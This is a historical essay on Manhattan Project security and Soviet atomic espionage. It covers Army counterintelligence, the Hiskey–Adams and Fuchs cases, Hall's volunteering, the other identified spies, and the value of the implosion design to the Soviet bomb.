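Los Alamos was a closed town on a remote site, where a barbed-wire fence separated the homes from the laboratories. Censors read the mail. When the physicist Richard Feynman exchanged letters containing coded puzzles, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop using code, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. Every worker in the district, including the construction crews, signed a pledge of silence.

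The district also gave bodyguards to its most important scientists. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, each had one with him almost constantly. The guards doubled as drivers, which hid their real job and made car accidents less likely. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, traveled as his special assistant.

When suspected espionage cases increased in 1943, Groves assigned some of his counterintelligence men to work undercover in offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and went through personnel records. Other squads posed as painters, gamblers or exterminators and followed suspects using telephoto cameras and hidden recorders. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Another took a job as a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within months.

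### What the investigators counted

The Army's own history of the project, the *Manhattan District History*, has a volume on intelligence and security that the Department of Energy declassified in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes its totals:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| General subversive investigations | more than 1,000 |
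| Classified information passed to unauthorized people | more than 1,500 |
| Suspected espionage | about 100 |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 |

Some later accounts omit the word "suspected". Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reprinted part of a New York Times article that turned these totals into 100 "confirmed" cases of espionage and 200 acts of sabotage. The Army's text supports neither claim. The difference is especially large for sabotage, because investigators never definitely established a single case by enemy agents. When someone drove nails through electric cables at Oak Ridge, they suspected disgruntled employees. They traced the failure of some giant magnets there to rust and dirt.

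Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235 and contrasted it with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. An employee who broke the rules usually received a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again.

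The Army's historians acknowledged that investigators had detected espionage attempts, but wrote that quick action in each case "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* dates their history to 1944, whereas the Times dates it to December 1945. The claim was wrong on either date, since Soviet intelligence had by then received thousands of pages. It was also optimistic given what the Army knew. By the autumn of 1944, American agents had found notes on the project in a Soviet spy's hotel room and a written outline of it in a chemist's luggage.

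### Which secret came first?

In a filmed interview with Freed (1963), Groves said that almost as soon as the project began, he had wanted to protect its secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan. American taxpayers were paying for the work, he said, and he had no right to give it away. But he called military surprise "the major purpose of the secrecy". He thought the shock of the bomb was one reason Japan surrendered so quickly.

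Groves was speaking long after the Soviet spies were exposed, when he had good reason to claim that he had seen the danger early. His actions partly support him. Army agents were pursuing Soviet contacts at Berkeley in the spring of 1943, although the Times article described the government as having a "huge blind spot" about Soviet spying. The agents found no Axis espionage against the project, so the serious spy cases were Soviet.

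Groves wanted to keep the secret from Americans too. Roosevelt would not let even the State Department know, and few members of Congress heard anything. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) quotes Groves's memoir on his rules for the press, which barred articles that might draw attention to any part of the project, even if they revealed nothing vital. He was particularly worried about readers who knew enough science to guess what was going on. Flerov had already guessed from scientists' self-imposed silence.

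*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* goes further and argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. It cites a remark by Groves, taken from the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2021 book on nuclear secrecy, that leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". The remark is about the Smyth Report, the official account of the project that the government published days after Hiroshima. It shows that Groves feared a fight in Congress once the public knew about the bomb, but not that he let spies go during the war to avoid one.

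Ordinary leaks were the most common type of case, at about fifteen for every suspected case of espionage. But case counts don't show how much time each kind took, and stopping loose talk kept the secret from Germans, Russians and congressmen alike. Groves's priorities are clearer from what he did when two aims conflicted. If security would slow the bomb down, he usually chose the bomb, as he did with Oppenheimer. When punishing a Soviet spy would have revealed that the project existed, the Army left the spy unpunished.

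### Berkeley, 1942–1944

In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work. This employee and several other Communists and sympathizers at the laboratory gave information to party members, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The FBI and the Western Defense Command discovered the leak by February 1943. In April they learned that a senior official at the Soviet Embassy had recently given a West Coast Communist leader money for espionage.

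Army agents quickly identified the employees. The laboratory dismissed them. The Army then drafted those it could and gave them non-sensitive jobs where it could keep watching them. This way the Army did not have to prove anything in court or explain the dismissals in public.

That August, Oppenheimer told Pash about another possible channel. He said a friend on the university's staff had been acting as a go-between for laboratory employees and Soviet representatives, after an official of a union organizing there recruited him. Oppenheimer refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. He then named Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature and soon lost his post. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets.

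In 1944 agents caught a scientist who had met Soviet consular officials and told them about reactors, some chemical data and the newly arrived British team. The laboratory dismissed him at once. He was probably Martin Kamen. Klehr and Haynes mention that Kamen was fired over contacts with Soviet officers, but they found no evidence that he took large amounts of information. They also write that Joseph Weinberg, a physicist later publicly accused of spying, left the project before he learned any secrets.

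As far as the Army knew, the Soviets then stopped trying to spy on Berkeley. Army security may have been the reason, but the NKGB also lacked a trusted science officer in the western states.

The Berkeley case gives little support to the attraction claim. The advice to stay at the laboratory came a month after Groves's appointment, but the Army did not finish taking over the research contracts until seven months after that advice. The party was also using a member who already worked there.

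### Hiskey and Adams

The NKGB tried for a long time to recruit Hiskey and failed because, according to Klehr and Haynes, he was already working for the GRU. By his own later account, he met Arthur Adams in a New York record shop in the autumn of 1941. Adams was a GRU officer living in the United States on false Canadian papers, without diplomatic cover. Hiskey told the FBI that they had bonded over left-wing songs and later discussed his idea for a seamless ping-pong ball. If Klehr and Haynes are right that Hiskey was spying before he talked with the NKGB's courier in March 1942, the GRU had a source in the American program months before the Army joined it.

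Hiskey moved to Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory in October 1943. In 1944 someone tipped off Army security that he was a Communist. Investigators followed him and saw him meet a man they later identified as Adams. They broke into Adams's New York hotel room without legal authority and found books on atomic theory and notes suggesting that he knew about the project. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him to active duty.

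The day after the notice arrived, Hiskey met Adams and then flew to Cleveland to see John Chapin, another chemist on the project, whom he hoped to pass on to Adams as a source. An undercover Army investigator sat next to him on the plane. Hiskey told the investigator that capitalism had to go and that some people would lose their heads in the process.

The Army then sent Hiskey to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. On the way, another investigator searched his luggage and found seven handwritten pages outlining the whole project, which Hiskey should have handed in when he left Chicago. The Army quietly took the luggage, and Hiskey never reported it missing. He spent the rest of his service in Hawaii, working on flamethrowers.

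Army security believed it could prosecute or court-martial Hiskey for keeping the notes. It decided not to, because a trial would have drawn attention to the secret project. With Hiskey off the project, it handed the Adams case to the FBI, which began watching Adams in late August 1944.

The FBI watched closely but stopped very little. In September its agents saw Adams meet Chapin. In October they broke into Adams's hotel room again and found a sheet of notes that mentioned K-25, the secret uranium plant at Oak Ridge. A month later Adams carried a heavy suitcase out of a friend's apartment and got into a car that belonged to Pavel Mikhailov, the acting Soviet consul in New York and head of the GRU's American station. Klehr and Haynes believe the suitcase held the last of his material on the bomb.

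Adams realized by January 1945 that he was under surveillance. The Army wanted to keep him from taking his knowledge to Moscow, but it also wanted to avoid an espionage trial, which "would bring the project out into the open". The FBI therefore prepared minor charges about his immigration and draft papers, to use only if he tried to leave the country. In February he escaped surveillance in a taxi and got as far as Portland, Oregon, where he noticed FBI agents following him again and bought a ticket back to New York.

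American officials were also wary of upsetting relations with the Soviet Union, an ally, and this affected Army policy outside the bomb project too. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, in June 1944 the head of Army intelligence, Clayton Bissell, shelved a proposal for stricter treatment of Communist officers, partly because it might offend the Soviets.

After Hiroshima, a trial could no longer reveal the project's existence, and the FBI pressed for action. But the most damaging evidence came from illegal searches and could not be used in court, and no FBI agent had ever seen Hiskey and Adams together. Chapin did not admit until 1946 that the two men had asked him to spy. Adams disappeared on January 23, 1946, and later turned up in Moscow. That October, the Justice Department decided the evidence against Hiskey and Chapin was too weak to indict them. Hiskey denied spying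 until he died in 1998.

Hiskey's removal came too late to keep much information from Moscow. In June 1944 Moscow received a letter from Adams with about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU sent Pervukhin, one of the officials overseeing the Soviet project, another 3,869 pages from Adams. Some of this material may have come from a different source, since Adams stayed at a Chicago hotel at least eight times in the ten months before Hiskey moved to the city. If so, the Army never found that source.

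### Did custody fail?

The Army did not detect any of the Los Alamos spies during the war, and at Chicago it acted only after Adams had collected thousands of pages. On that evidence, the Army failed to protect the project's secrets. A more generous reading is that it blocked most recruitment attempts but missed a few people it already trusted.

The NKGB's New York station had only one recruit for ENORMOZ by late 1944, which gives some support to the generous reading of the Army's security. But American security was only one of the station's difficulties. It also had few officers for a large country, and it wasted effort on Hiskey, who was a source for its rival. The 100 suspected cases do not show how much espionage the Army prevented, because nobody knows how many of the suspects were spies.

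The Army did better against the Berkeley group than against people like Fuchs, who came with the British team and had offered himself to the Soviets years earlier. The Berkeley employees passed their information through local Communists to a consulate, and counterintelligence agents found the whole chain. Someone with a clearance who kept away from the party was much harder to spot. The Department of Energy concludes that probably nobody could have kept Soviet spies out of the project altogether, given how many Americans sympathized with communism. That is fair in general but too lenient in Hiskey's case, because investigators had the essential warning about him years before they removed him.

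Some of the protection that worked did not depend on the Army running the laboratories. The FBI and the Western Defense Command uncovered the first Berkeley group while the Army was still taking over the research contracts, and the FBI could have watched Adams as easily if a private company had employed Hiskey. The closed town, the censors and the agents planted among the staff depended much more on Army control. The Army used these measures most heavily at Los Alamos, where it needed them most, but they did not catch the spies there.

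## Who passed secrets to the Soviet Union?

The table lists seven people who worked on the bomb in the United States, Britain or Canada and who, on strong evidence, helped Soviet intelligence. Army security detected none of them during the war. The table omits Clarence Hiskey, whom the Army removed in 1944. Vassiliev's *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files* (2007) supplies most of the detail on those who worked for the NKGB.

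| Source | Site and job | Service | Dates | How contact began | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Birmingham, New York, then Los Alamos; theoretical physicist | GRU, then NKGB | From 1941 | Offered information through an exiled German Communist | Uranium enrichment theory; bomb design |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos; physicist | NKGB | From October 1944 | Went looking for a Soviet official in New York | Plutonium bomb research |
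| David Greenglass | Los Alamos; Army machinist | NKGB | From late 1944 | His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, asked him through his wife | Workshops; implosion parts |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos; Army technician | NKGB, possibly GRU earlier | By 1945 | Through a lawyer who was a friend of his brother | Engineering work; measurements at the Trinity test |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge, then Dayton, Ohio; Army technician | GRU | From 1944 | The GRU trained him in Moscow before the war reached the United States | Radiation safety work in the plants |
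| Russell McNutt | Kellex, an engineering firm in New York; engineer | NKGB | By February 1944 | Through Julius Rosenberg | Drawings of the K-25 uranium plant |
| Alan Nunn May | Cambridge, then Montreal; physicist | GRU | By 1945 | The GRU sought him out as a Communist | Reactor research; uranium samples |

Greenglass, Seborer and Koval were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, through which the Army supplied the project with drafted men who had technical training. Koval was already a Soviet agent when he joined. The GRU had sent him to the United States in 1940, before the first known Soviet report of a bomb project, so it cannot have sent him to spy on one. The Army later assigned him to Oak Ridge. Conscription brought in skilled workers quickly, and the Army's background checks missed all three men.

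McNutt took much longer to identify. American codebreakers knew him only by a cover name, "Fogel", and their notes in the Wilson Center's *New York KGB Station ▬ Moscow Center Cables, 1944* (2010) describe him as unidentified. Historians identified him after Vassiliev's notebooks became public in 2009. The Department of Energy's web history of the espionage predates that identification and some others, so it undercounts the spies.

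### Fuchs and his British clearance

Klaus Fuchs was a German Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Early in the war the British detained him as an enemy alien and sent him to Canada, then let him return in 1941. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, wanted him to do calculations for the bomb. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* includes Peierls's recollection that officials at first forbade him to tell Fuchs what the work was about. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do, and the officials gave way.

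Government ministries did not wait for the security checks on Fuchs, which took several months. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* describes how, before Fuchs's clearance was complete, Peierls took him to Cambridge to meet Hans Halban, a member of the British project's five-man technical committee. Some MI5 officers later expressed horror at how carelessly the ministries had advanced Fuchs's career.

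British officials already had a German police report that Fuchs belonged to the Communist Party and had spoken for it in election campaigns. They discounted the report because it came from the Gestapo. After Fuchs's trial, Prime Minister Clement Attlee claimed that someone had looked into the report and found nothing to support it, but the files contain no sign of such an inquiry.

When Fuchs went to the United States in late 1943, the Army did not repeat the checks. The British Supply Mission assured Groves that British security had cleared every member of the team, and Groves accepted this. An agreement between two governments had therefore allowed a known Communist to avoid investigation by the Army. State involvement weakened security in this case, but it gave nobody a new reason to target the program.

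Sources disagree about when Fuchs began to spy, but he seems to have started by August 1941. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his offer to late 1941, when he contacted Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German Communist who put him in touch with the GRU. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates it to 1942. However, in November 1943 the head of the GRU told Fitin that Fuchs had been a source since August 1941, and the GRU's list of when it forwarded his material begins on September 22, 1941. The GRU chief also wrote that his service had "recruited" Fuchs on Kuczynski's recommendation. This fits MI5's account, since a service can register a volunteer as a recruit, but the evidence that Fuchs volunteered comes from the British side.

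The NKGB found Fuchs separately. In November 1943 its London officers came across his name while checking the German and Austrian contacts of Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist who was their source "Eric" in the Cambridge laboratory. They asked an émigré about Fuchs. The émigré refused to discuss him and behaved so strangely that the officers suspected he already knew of some secret work. Fuchs had himself recommended Broda to the GRU as a possible recruit that April, when the NKGB had been meeting Broda since January.

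The GRU handed Fuchs over to the NKGB in January 1944. On February 5 he met Harry Gold, an American courier, in New York. Fuchs carried a green book and a tennis ball so that Gold would recognize him. Gold's report survives in Vassiliev's notes, and a cable from New York about the meeting is among the decrypted messages that the Wilson Center published. The two accounts match on the date, Fuchs's caution and much of what he said.

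Fuchs told Gold that the US Army directly controlled the American work, which bears on the attraction claim. New York cabled this to Fitin on February 9, so Moscow knew by then who ran the project. On February 15, Moscow told New York to be careful with Fuchs because counterintelligence might be watching and his former GRU handlers were indiscreet. The plan to place agents near Oak Ridge and Los Alamos dates from the same month, so the people who wrote it may have seen the cable, but they gave technical reasons for the plan.

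In New York, Fuchs worked on separating uranium isotopes by diffusion. He told Gold that the project kept its work in "water-tight compartments". As the Army intended, this limited what he could safely collect, but he promised Gold everything from his own and Peierls's groups and as much as he could get from elsewhere. When Gold asked for an overall plan of the process, Fuchs was annoyed, because he had already supplied one in Britain and thought it would be dangerous to carry papers unrelated to his current job.

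The NKGB then lost track of Fuchs, who had expected to return to Britain but went to Los Alamos in August 1944. When Gold visited Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts in October, she thought Fuchs had gone to England. On November 2 she reported that he had telephoned from Chicago and was working in New Mexico. Gold saw him again on February 21, 1945, after an attempt two days earlier failed because the sister's husband was at home.

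Security at Los Alamos made further contact difficult but did not prevent it. Fuchs could go to Santa Fe only one day a month and had to write reports on the people he met. He proposed June for the next meeting, partly to limit meetings near the laboratory. Gold brought his mother west as cover. Fuchs and Gold met in June and again in September, when Fuchs arrived late and Gold thought he looked nervous for the first time.

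Fuchs refused money at the February meeting. He asked only that Soviet forces search the Gestapo offices in Kiel and Berlin and destroy his file before anyone else found it. He did not know that the British had already received the crucial information and ignored it.

### Hall's search for a Soviet official

Theodore Hall was 19 and working at Los Alamos when he took leave in New York in October 1944. He wanted to discuss the bomb with an official Soviet representative but did not know any. He first tried a company that distributed Soviet films. Its director refused to hear about military matters and sent him to a journalist who covered the war for the newspaper *Russian Voice*. The NKGB knew the journalist as "Beck", and his account of meeting Hall is in Vassiliev's notes.

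Beck talked about politics and education for about an hour while Hall grew more nervous. When Hall started biting his nails, Beck showed him a newspaper clipping about American flying bombs and asked whether that was what worried him. "No, it's much worse than that," Hall replied. He explained the atomic bomb and produced a neatly written report whose last page listed the project's physicists. He said the design of the casing was not his department, but he could find out about it.

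Beck suspected a trap but took the report anyway, reasoning that anyone planning a raid would have waited until a Soviet officer was present. His wife went out on the pretext of shopping to look for surveillance. She later carried the report away while Beck walked around the neighborhood to draw off any watchers.

Days passed without an introduction to a Soviet official, so Hall's friend Saville Sax took another copy to the consulate. Sax knew the vice consul's name because his mother had met the man at a reception for a war charity. This time an NKGB officer received Sax. Soviet intelligence dealt with Hall directly only after he had gone through a film company and a newspaper and then sent Sax to the consulate. It had made the bomb its top scientific priority 14 months earlier but had done nothing to recruit him.

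Moscow was very interested once it heard. Sax became Hall's courier and traveled to Albuquerque in the spring of 1945, posing as a prospective student at the university there. Officials briefly questioned him about his citizenship and draft papers as he got off the bus. He attended lectures for three days. To bring Hall's notes home, he copied them onto a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink, and burned the originals. An NKGB officer in New York developed the newspaper but could not make out some of the words.

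### The Greenglasses

David Greenglass came to the NKGB through his family. His sister Ethel was married to Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of sources in other industries. Late in 1944 the Rosenbergs asked David's wife, Ruth, how she felt about the Soviet Union. Julius reported that she called socialism the world's only hope and said it would be a privilege to help. He gave her questions to take to New Mexico, including how many people worked at the site, what was already running and how well the Army guarded it. Ethel urged caution. Ruth was to talk to David only outdoors and memorize his answers.

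David was willing, and Ruth reported that he had already been thinking about it. He later testified that he had not known he was working on an atomic bomb until Ruth told him, and that she had learned it from Rosenberg. If that is true, compartmentalization had kept David, a machinist, from knowing what he was making until he learned it through a Soviet agent's question.

Moscow still knew little about the laboratory. In December 1944 it sent a list of questions for Greenglass that treated Los Alamos and "Camp-2", the NKGB's name for the laboratory, as separate places 40 miles apart. It also refused to let an NKGB officer meet Greenglass, because he and Rosenberg were relatives and could meet without attracting attention.

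Gold visited the Greenglasses on his June 1945 trip to see Fuchs. David needed time to prepare his material and asked Gold to come back later that day. Gold left the couple a considerable sum of money and reported that both were happy to have it.

### The fourth spy at Los Alamos

Oscar Seborer, whose role Klehr and Haynes made public in 2019, had studied electrical engineering before joining the Army in October 1942. He worked at Oak Ridge, moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and stayed until 1946. His unit measured the seismic effects of the Trinity test.

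The case against Oscar Seborer combines two independent sources. One is Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1955 he told an acquaintance, who was secretly an FBI informant, that he had been the intermediary between a Russian and two Seborer brothers. Needleman wrote beside Oscar's name that Oscar had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper.

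The other source is a 1947 message from Moscow, which Vassiliev copied into a different notebook. It concerned a group that someone at Amtorg had organized. Three members were brothers, and one of them, "Godsend", had supplied information from Los Alamos. Moscow asked whether he could go back. In May 1947 Seborer applied for a civilian job at the laboratory but withdrew the application a month later. So many details match that the identification is hard to doubt.

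What Seborer gave away is much less certain. The 1947 message described the group as hardly used, which is difficult to reconcile with Needleman's claim about a formula. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer had supplied information to the GRU before the NKGB took over the group in 1945. Needleman knew Arthur Adams, Hiskey's GRU handler, and the FBI found notes on Oak Ridge in Adams's room while Seborer was stationed there. Klehr and Haynes acknowledge that Koval could have supplied those notes instead. They also cite a Soviet decoration that Seborer received in 1964, but their source is a 2015 Russian blog post. Seborer was a spy at Los Alamos, but his importance cannot yet be determined without access to the Russian archives.

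### Doubtful accusations

The invented spy "Perseus" caused confusion because his creators used part of a real case. In their memoirs, retired KGB officers gave him a second cover name, "Mlad", which Moscow had given to Hall on November 16, 1944, but the biography they gave him did not fit Hall. "Persian" was also a real cover name, but it belonged to McNutt.

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist, came under suspicion because he moved to the Soviet Union in 1950. He did have access to secrets. Coldspur recounts that Halban invited him to interview for the Montreal laboratory in autumn 1942, and that he later worked closely with the spy Nunn May on an experimental reactor. But neither his defection nor his work with Nunn May shows that he passed secrets during the war. Without a document or witness tying him to a wartime delivery, he should not be counted among those who did.

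The most serious accusations came from Pavel Sudoplatov, a former senior officer of Soviet state security, who claimed in a 1994 memoir that Oppenheimer, Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. Vassiliev's notes contradict this most clearly for Oppenheimer, because they show the NKGB writing about him in a way it would not write about its own agent. When New York asked for information about him in December 1944, Moscow replied that it knew only that he worked at Camp-2 and was a major authority who oversaw the work there. In the autumn of 1945 the NKGB was still listing him as a target.

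The notes do not rule out an unknown connection between Oppenheimer and the GRU. However, in February 1944 the NKGB planned to ask for his transfer if the GRU had already recruited him, and in its later papers, the NKGB still regarded him as someone it needed to approach.

Sudoplatov's claim that Fermi helped Soviet intelligence is also doubtful. Under the NKGB's plan for the June 1945 Academy celebrations, officers were to find out the political views of the invited American scientists, including Fermi. They would hardly have needed to do this if he was already helping them. In February 1944, Gold reported that Fuchs had mentioned the Americans were not telling Bohr everything. This shows that Moscow was getting news of Bohr from someone else, and it does not support Sudoplatov's claim about him.

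### The people Moscow chose

Of the project's identified spies, only Fuchs and Hall clearly volunteered, although the spies are usually described as mostly volunteers. An unknown man also volunteered by leaving secret documents at the New York consulate in the summer of 1944. Rosenberg recruited McNutt and Greenglass, and Seborer was recruited through his family and Needleman. These recruitments worked because the recruits already trusted the people who asked them.

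Moscow usually failed when it tried to recruit a particular scientist. It failed with both Oppenheimer and Hiskey. In April 1943, Soviet officers in New York interviewed a physicist codenamed "Quantum". He first refused to explain his findings anywhere but the Soviet Union, then agreed to explain them only to one senior official, in person. The official left before they could arrange a meeting. Moscow wanted Quantum to get a job on the bomb project and was prepared to pay him based on how important his information was, but by November it had decided that he was unreliable and cared only about money.

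Oak Ridge particularly frustrated the NKGB. It told a longtime agent, "Bir", to get a job there, and he did so at the end of 1944, but it then repeatedly failed to contact him. In February 1945 McNutt received a job offer at the site, which delighted Moscow because it believed it had no agents there. McNutt was not interested because the job paid $80 a week compared with his current $75, the site had no housing for families, and he had put $20,000 into a summer hotel near New York.

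Moscow told its officers to appeal to McNutt's sense of civic duty and offer him extra money, and suggested that a relative could run the hotel. McNutt then cited his wife's illness, and his employer did not repeat its offer. He stayed in New York, where in May he handed over drawings of one of the plant's buildings. Soviet intelligence could make Oak Ridge a priority, but it could not order an American engineer to move there. The Army could send a drafted technician wherever it wanted, and it had sent Koval to Oak Ridge without knowing that he worked for the GRU.

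Fear of getting caught also deterred some sympathizers. In October 1945 an NKGB source urged Joseph Weinberg, a physicist from the Berkeley group, to help the Soviet Union obtain the bomb. According to the source's report, Weinberg agreed that the Soviets should have it but said that security made it impossible to pass material. He also feared that any accomplice might be an informer and that discovery would damage U.S.-Soviet relations. The account is second-hand, and Weinberg may have been making a polite excuse. Still, it suggests that security prevented some espionage, which a count of arrests would not show.

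### Fitin's complaint

On November 5, 1944, Fitin approved the plan that described intelligence work in the United States as "going badly" and London as the better source. Vassiliev copied the passage from pages 224 and 225 of the first volume of the ENORMOZ file. The NKGB already knew of most of the American scientists and organizations working on the bomb, and headquarters blamed the New York station for not reaching them. Moscow had sent New York briefings based on the London material, as well as "a prepared agent", but the station had not made full use of them and had recruited only McNutt.

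Fitin had already made this complaint in his August 1943 request for the GRU's sources, where he called the work unsatisfactory, "especially in the USA". The request is filed among papers from 1944, so its date is somewhat uncertain, but it describes the Soviet laboratory as still getting organized, which fits 1943 better.

The November plan was somewhat unfair to New York. The prepared agent was almost certainly Fuchs, who had been giving Gold material in New York since February, yet the plan listed him among the agents in England. London may therefore have received credit for some of New York's results. But New York had lost track of Fuchs over the summer, so headquarters had reason to be annoyed.

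The London station's advantage came from sympathizers already in useful jobs. Broda was a longtime Communist who wrote his first report on the project without being asked. Another source, Melita Norwood, was a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Association, which did metallurgical work for the project. Soviet intelligence had recruited her in 1935, more than three years before the discovery of fission. In June 1945 the London station reported that it had obtained over 35 reports from her office and planned to have keys made for the safe.

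The complaint was out of date almost as soon as Fitin approved it. Hall had given Beck his report 13 days earlier, and New York cabled the news to Moscow six days after the approval. By March 1945 New York counted Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, McNutt and Bir as sources on the bomb. Even then, it told Moscow that these sources could not provide everything the Soviet Union needed, and that the goal should be at least as much good material as there already was on aircraft and radar.

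Soviet intelligence from Los Alamos improved suddenly in the winter of 1944–45 because a young physicist had decided in October to help. The stolen documents alone might suggest that Soviet interest jumped that winter, but the laboratory had been on the NKGB's target list since February 1944. The improvement is therefore no evidence for the attraction claim.

When the New York station casually reported the unknown visitor's documents in a list of enclosures, headquarters in Moscow replied on August 28, 1944, that receiving material from a stranger showed how poor the station's work was. Moscow accused the station of leaving the problem "to chance" and told it to identify the man. A year later, Moscow complained that the station had not sent a single new lead on the bomb in 1945.

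### Did the American monopoly create volunteers?

Communist conviction is the clearest common motive among the project's spies. Fuchs, Broda and Norwood were party members, and Greenglass, Hall and Seborer came from Communist circles. Money mattered less. Fuchs accepted occasional gifts from the GRU but turned down $1,000 from the NKGB in 1945, saying that the Soviets needed it more. Broda was offended when his handlers gave him more than his expenses. Greenglass took the money Gold brought him, but he had already agreed to help.

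Hall's reasons were more complicated. He had belonged to the Young Communist League but had grown less enthusiastic because he found its leaders narrow-minded. When Beck asked why he would reveal American secrets, he called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He said that since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviet Union should at least follow its progress, so that those countries could not blackmail the Soviets at a peace conference. Beck was writing for Soviet intelligence and had reason to make Hall sound politically sympathetic. But the fear of blackmail is specific enough to take seriously, and Hall could have felt it without much faith in communism.

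If one country's monopoly on a weapon can turn its scientists into spies, governments face a risk that doesn't depend on how hard foreign services try to recruit them. Other people at Los Alamos shared some of Hall's unease. Greenglass reported in December 1944 that the laboratory's leaders were openly trying to keep information from the Russians, and that left-wing workers resented this treatment of an ally. Hall's roommate also objected and said he would tell the Soviets about the project if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already done something similar, the roommate retracted his statement and moved out within two weeks, but he apparently did not report Hall.

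Far more people objected to the American atomic monopoly than spied because of it. After Hiroshima, most of the prominent scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum to the government calling for international control of atomic energy and for sharing information with other countries. Fuchs told Gold that 95 percent of the staff agreed with it. That may be an exaggeration, but only four spies at the laboratory are known, all with Communist connections. The monopoly seems to have given people who already sympathized with the Soviet Union another reason to spy, but there is little sign that it led anyone else to do so.

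Klaus Fuchs offered to help the Soviet Union in 1941, just after Germany invaded it, and later said he believed the Soviets had a right to know about the work on the bomb. Fear of an American monopoly cannot explain his offer, because the main bomb project was then British and the United States had not committed to building a bomb.

Hall was worried about which countries would have the bomb, so he would have had the same reason to go to the Soviets if a private company had built it for the American government. State control of the project may have made the secrecy more irritating, since Army officers were telling scientists to keep the Russians out.

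## What did the Soviet Union gain?

Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev cited in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. If that figure includes the GRU's material, nearly half of it came through Arthur Adams, whose two known batches in the summer of 1944 totaled almost 4,900 pages. Page count is a poor measure of value, however, and historians generally give more weight to a much smaller set of papers in which Fuchs and Hall described how to make a plutonium bomb work.

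The rest covered nearly every stage of bomb-making. Hall reported on ways of separating uranium isotopes, and Fuchs on the electromagnetic method. McNutt supplied drawings of the K-25 plant, Nunn May sent data on the Canadian reactor, and a still unidentified source provided information on plutonium. The Soviets also received a few physical samples. Nunn May handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, tens of millions of times less than a bomb needs, and Greenglass provided a piece of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism.

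In *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project*, Visgin (1992) published two of the summaries that Soviet intelligence made from this material. In the first, prepared for an oral briefing of Kurchatov, officers predicted a test around July 10, 1945, with the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The actual test came six days later and was several times stronger. In October Merkulov sent Beria the second, a seven-page description of the finished weapon, and ordered only four copies.

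The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin probably saw the July forecast just before he met President Truman at Potsdam. Truman mentioned a new weapon there without saying what it was, but Stalin already knew. The Soviets knew much less about American plans. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that he has seen no evidence that they had intelligence on the plan to bomb Japan, and he believes Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise.

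### Why implosion mattered most

The most valuable thing Fuchs and Hall told Moscow may have been that a plutonium gun bomb would fizzle. Two historians make that judgment in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin's history of the first Soviet bomb. Spontaneous fission, which Flerov had helped discover in uranium, would cause the failure. Soviet physicists understood the effect but had no plutonium in which to measure it.

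Soviet scientists did not have a working reactor until December 1946. Without the warning from espionage, they might have spent the time before then designing a gun-type plutonium bomb that could not work, and started on implosion only after they tested their own plutonium and discovered the problem.

Implosion also suited a country short of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's supply, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that the Americans controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Gordin argues that the Soviets' poor ore was adequate for making plutonium in a reactor, but that producing enough uranium-235 from it for a gun bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium was useless in a bomb without implosion. The stolen design therefore undermined the Western policy of controlling ore to stop other countries from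 building a bomb.

Holloway's explanation for the Soviet choice gives luck a larger role. The Soviet Union pursued uranium-235 and plutonium at the same time, as the Americans had, but its enrichment plants had so many problems that they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the plants had worked sooner, he says, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun bomb.

Soviet leaders, especially Beria, feared that the Americans or British were feeding them false information, so it helped to have two sources for the implosion design. According to the Department of Energy, Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's but supported it. Neither man knew that the other was spying, and an FBI deception would have had to include both of them.

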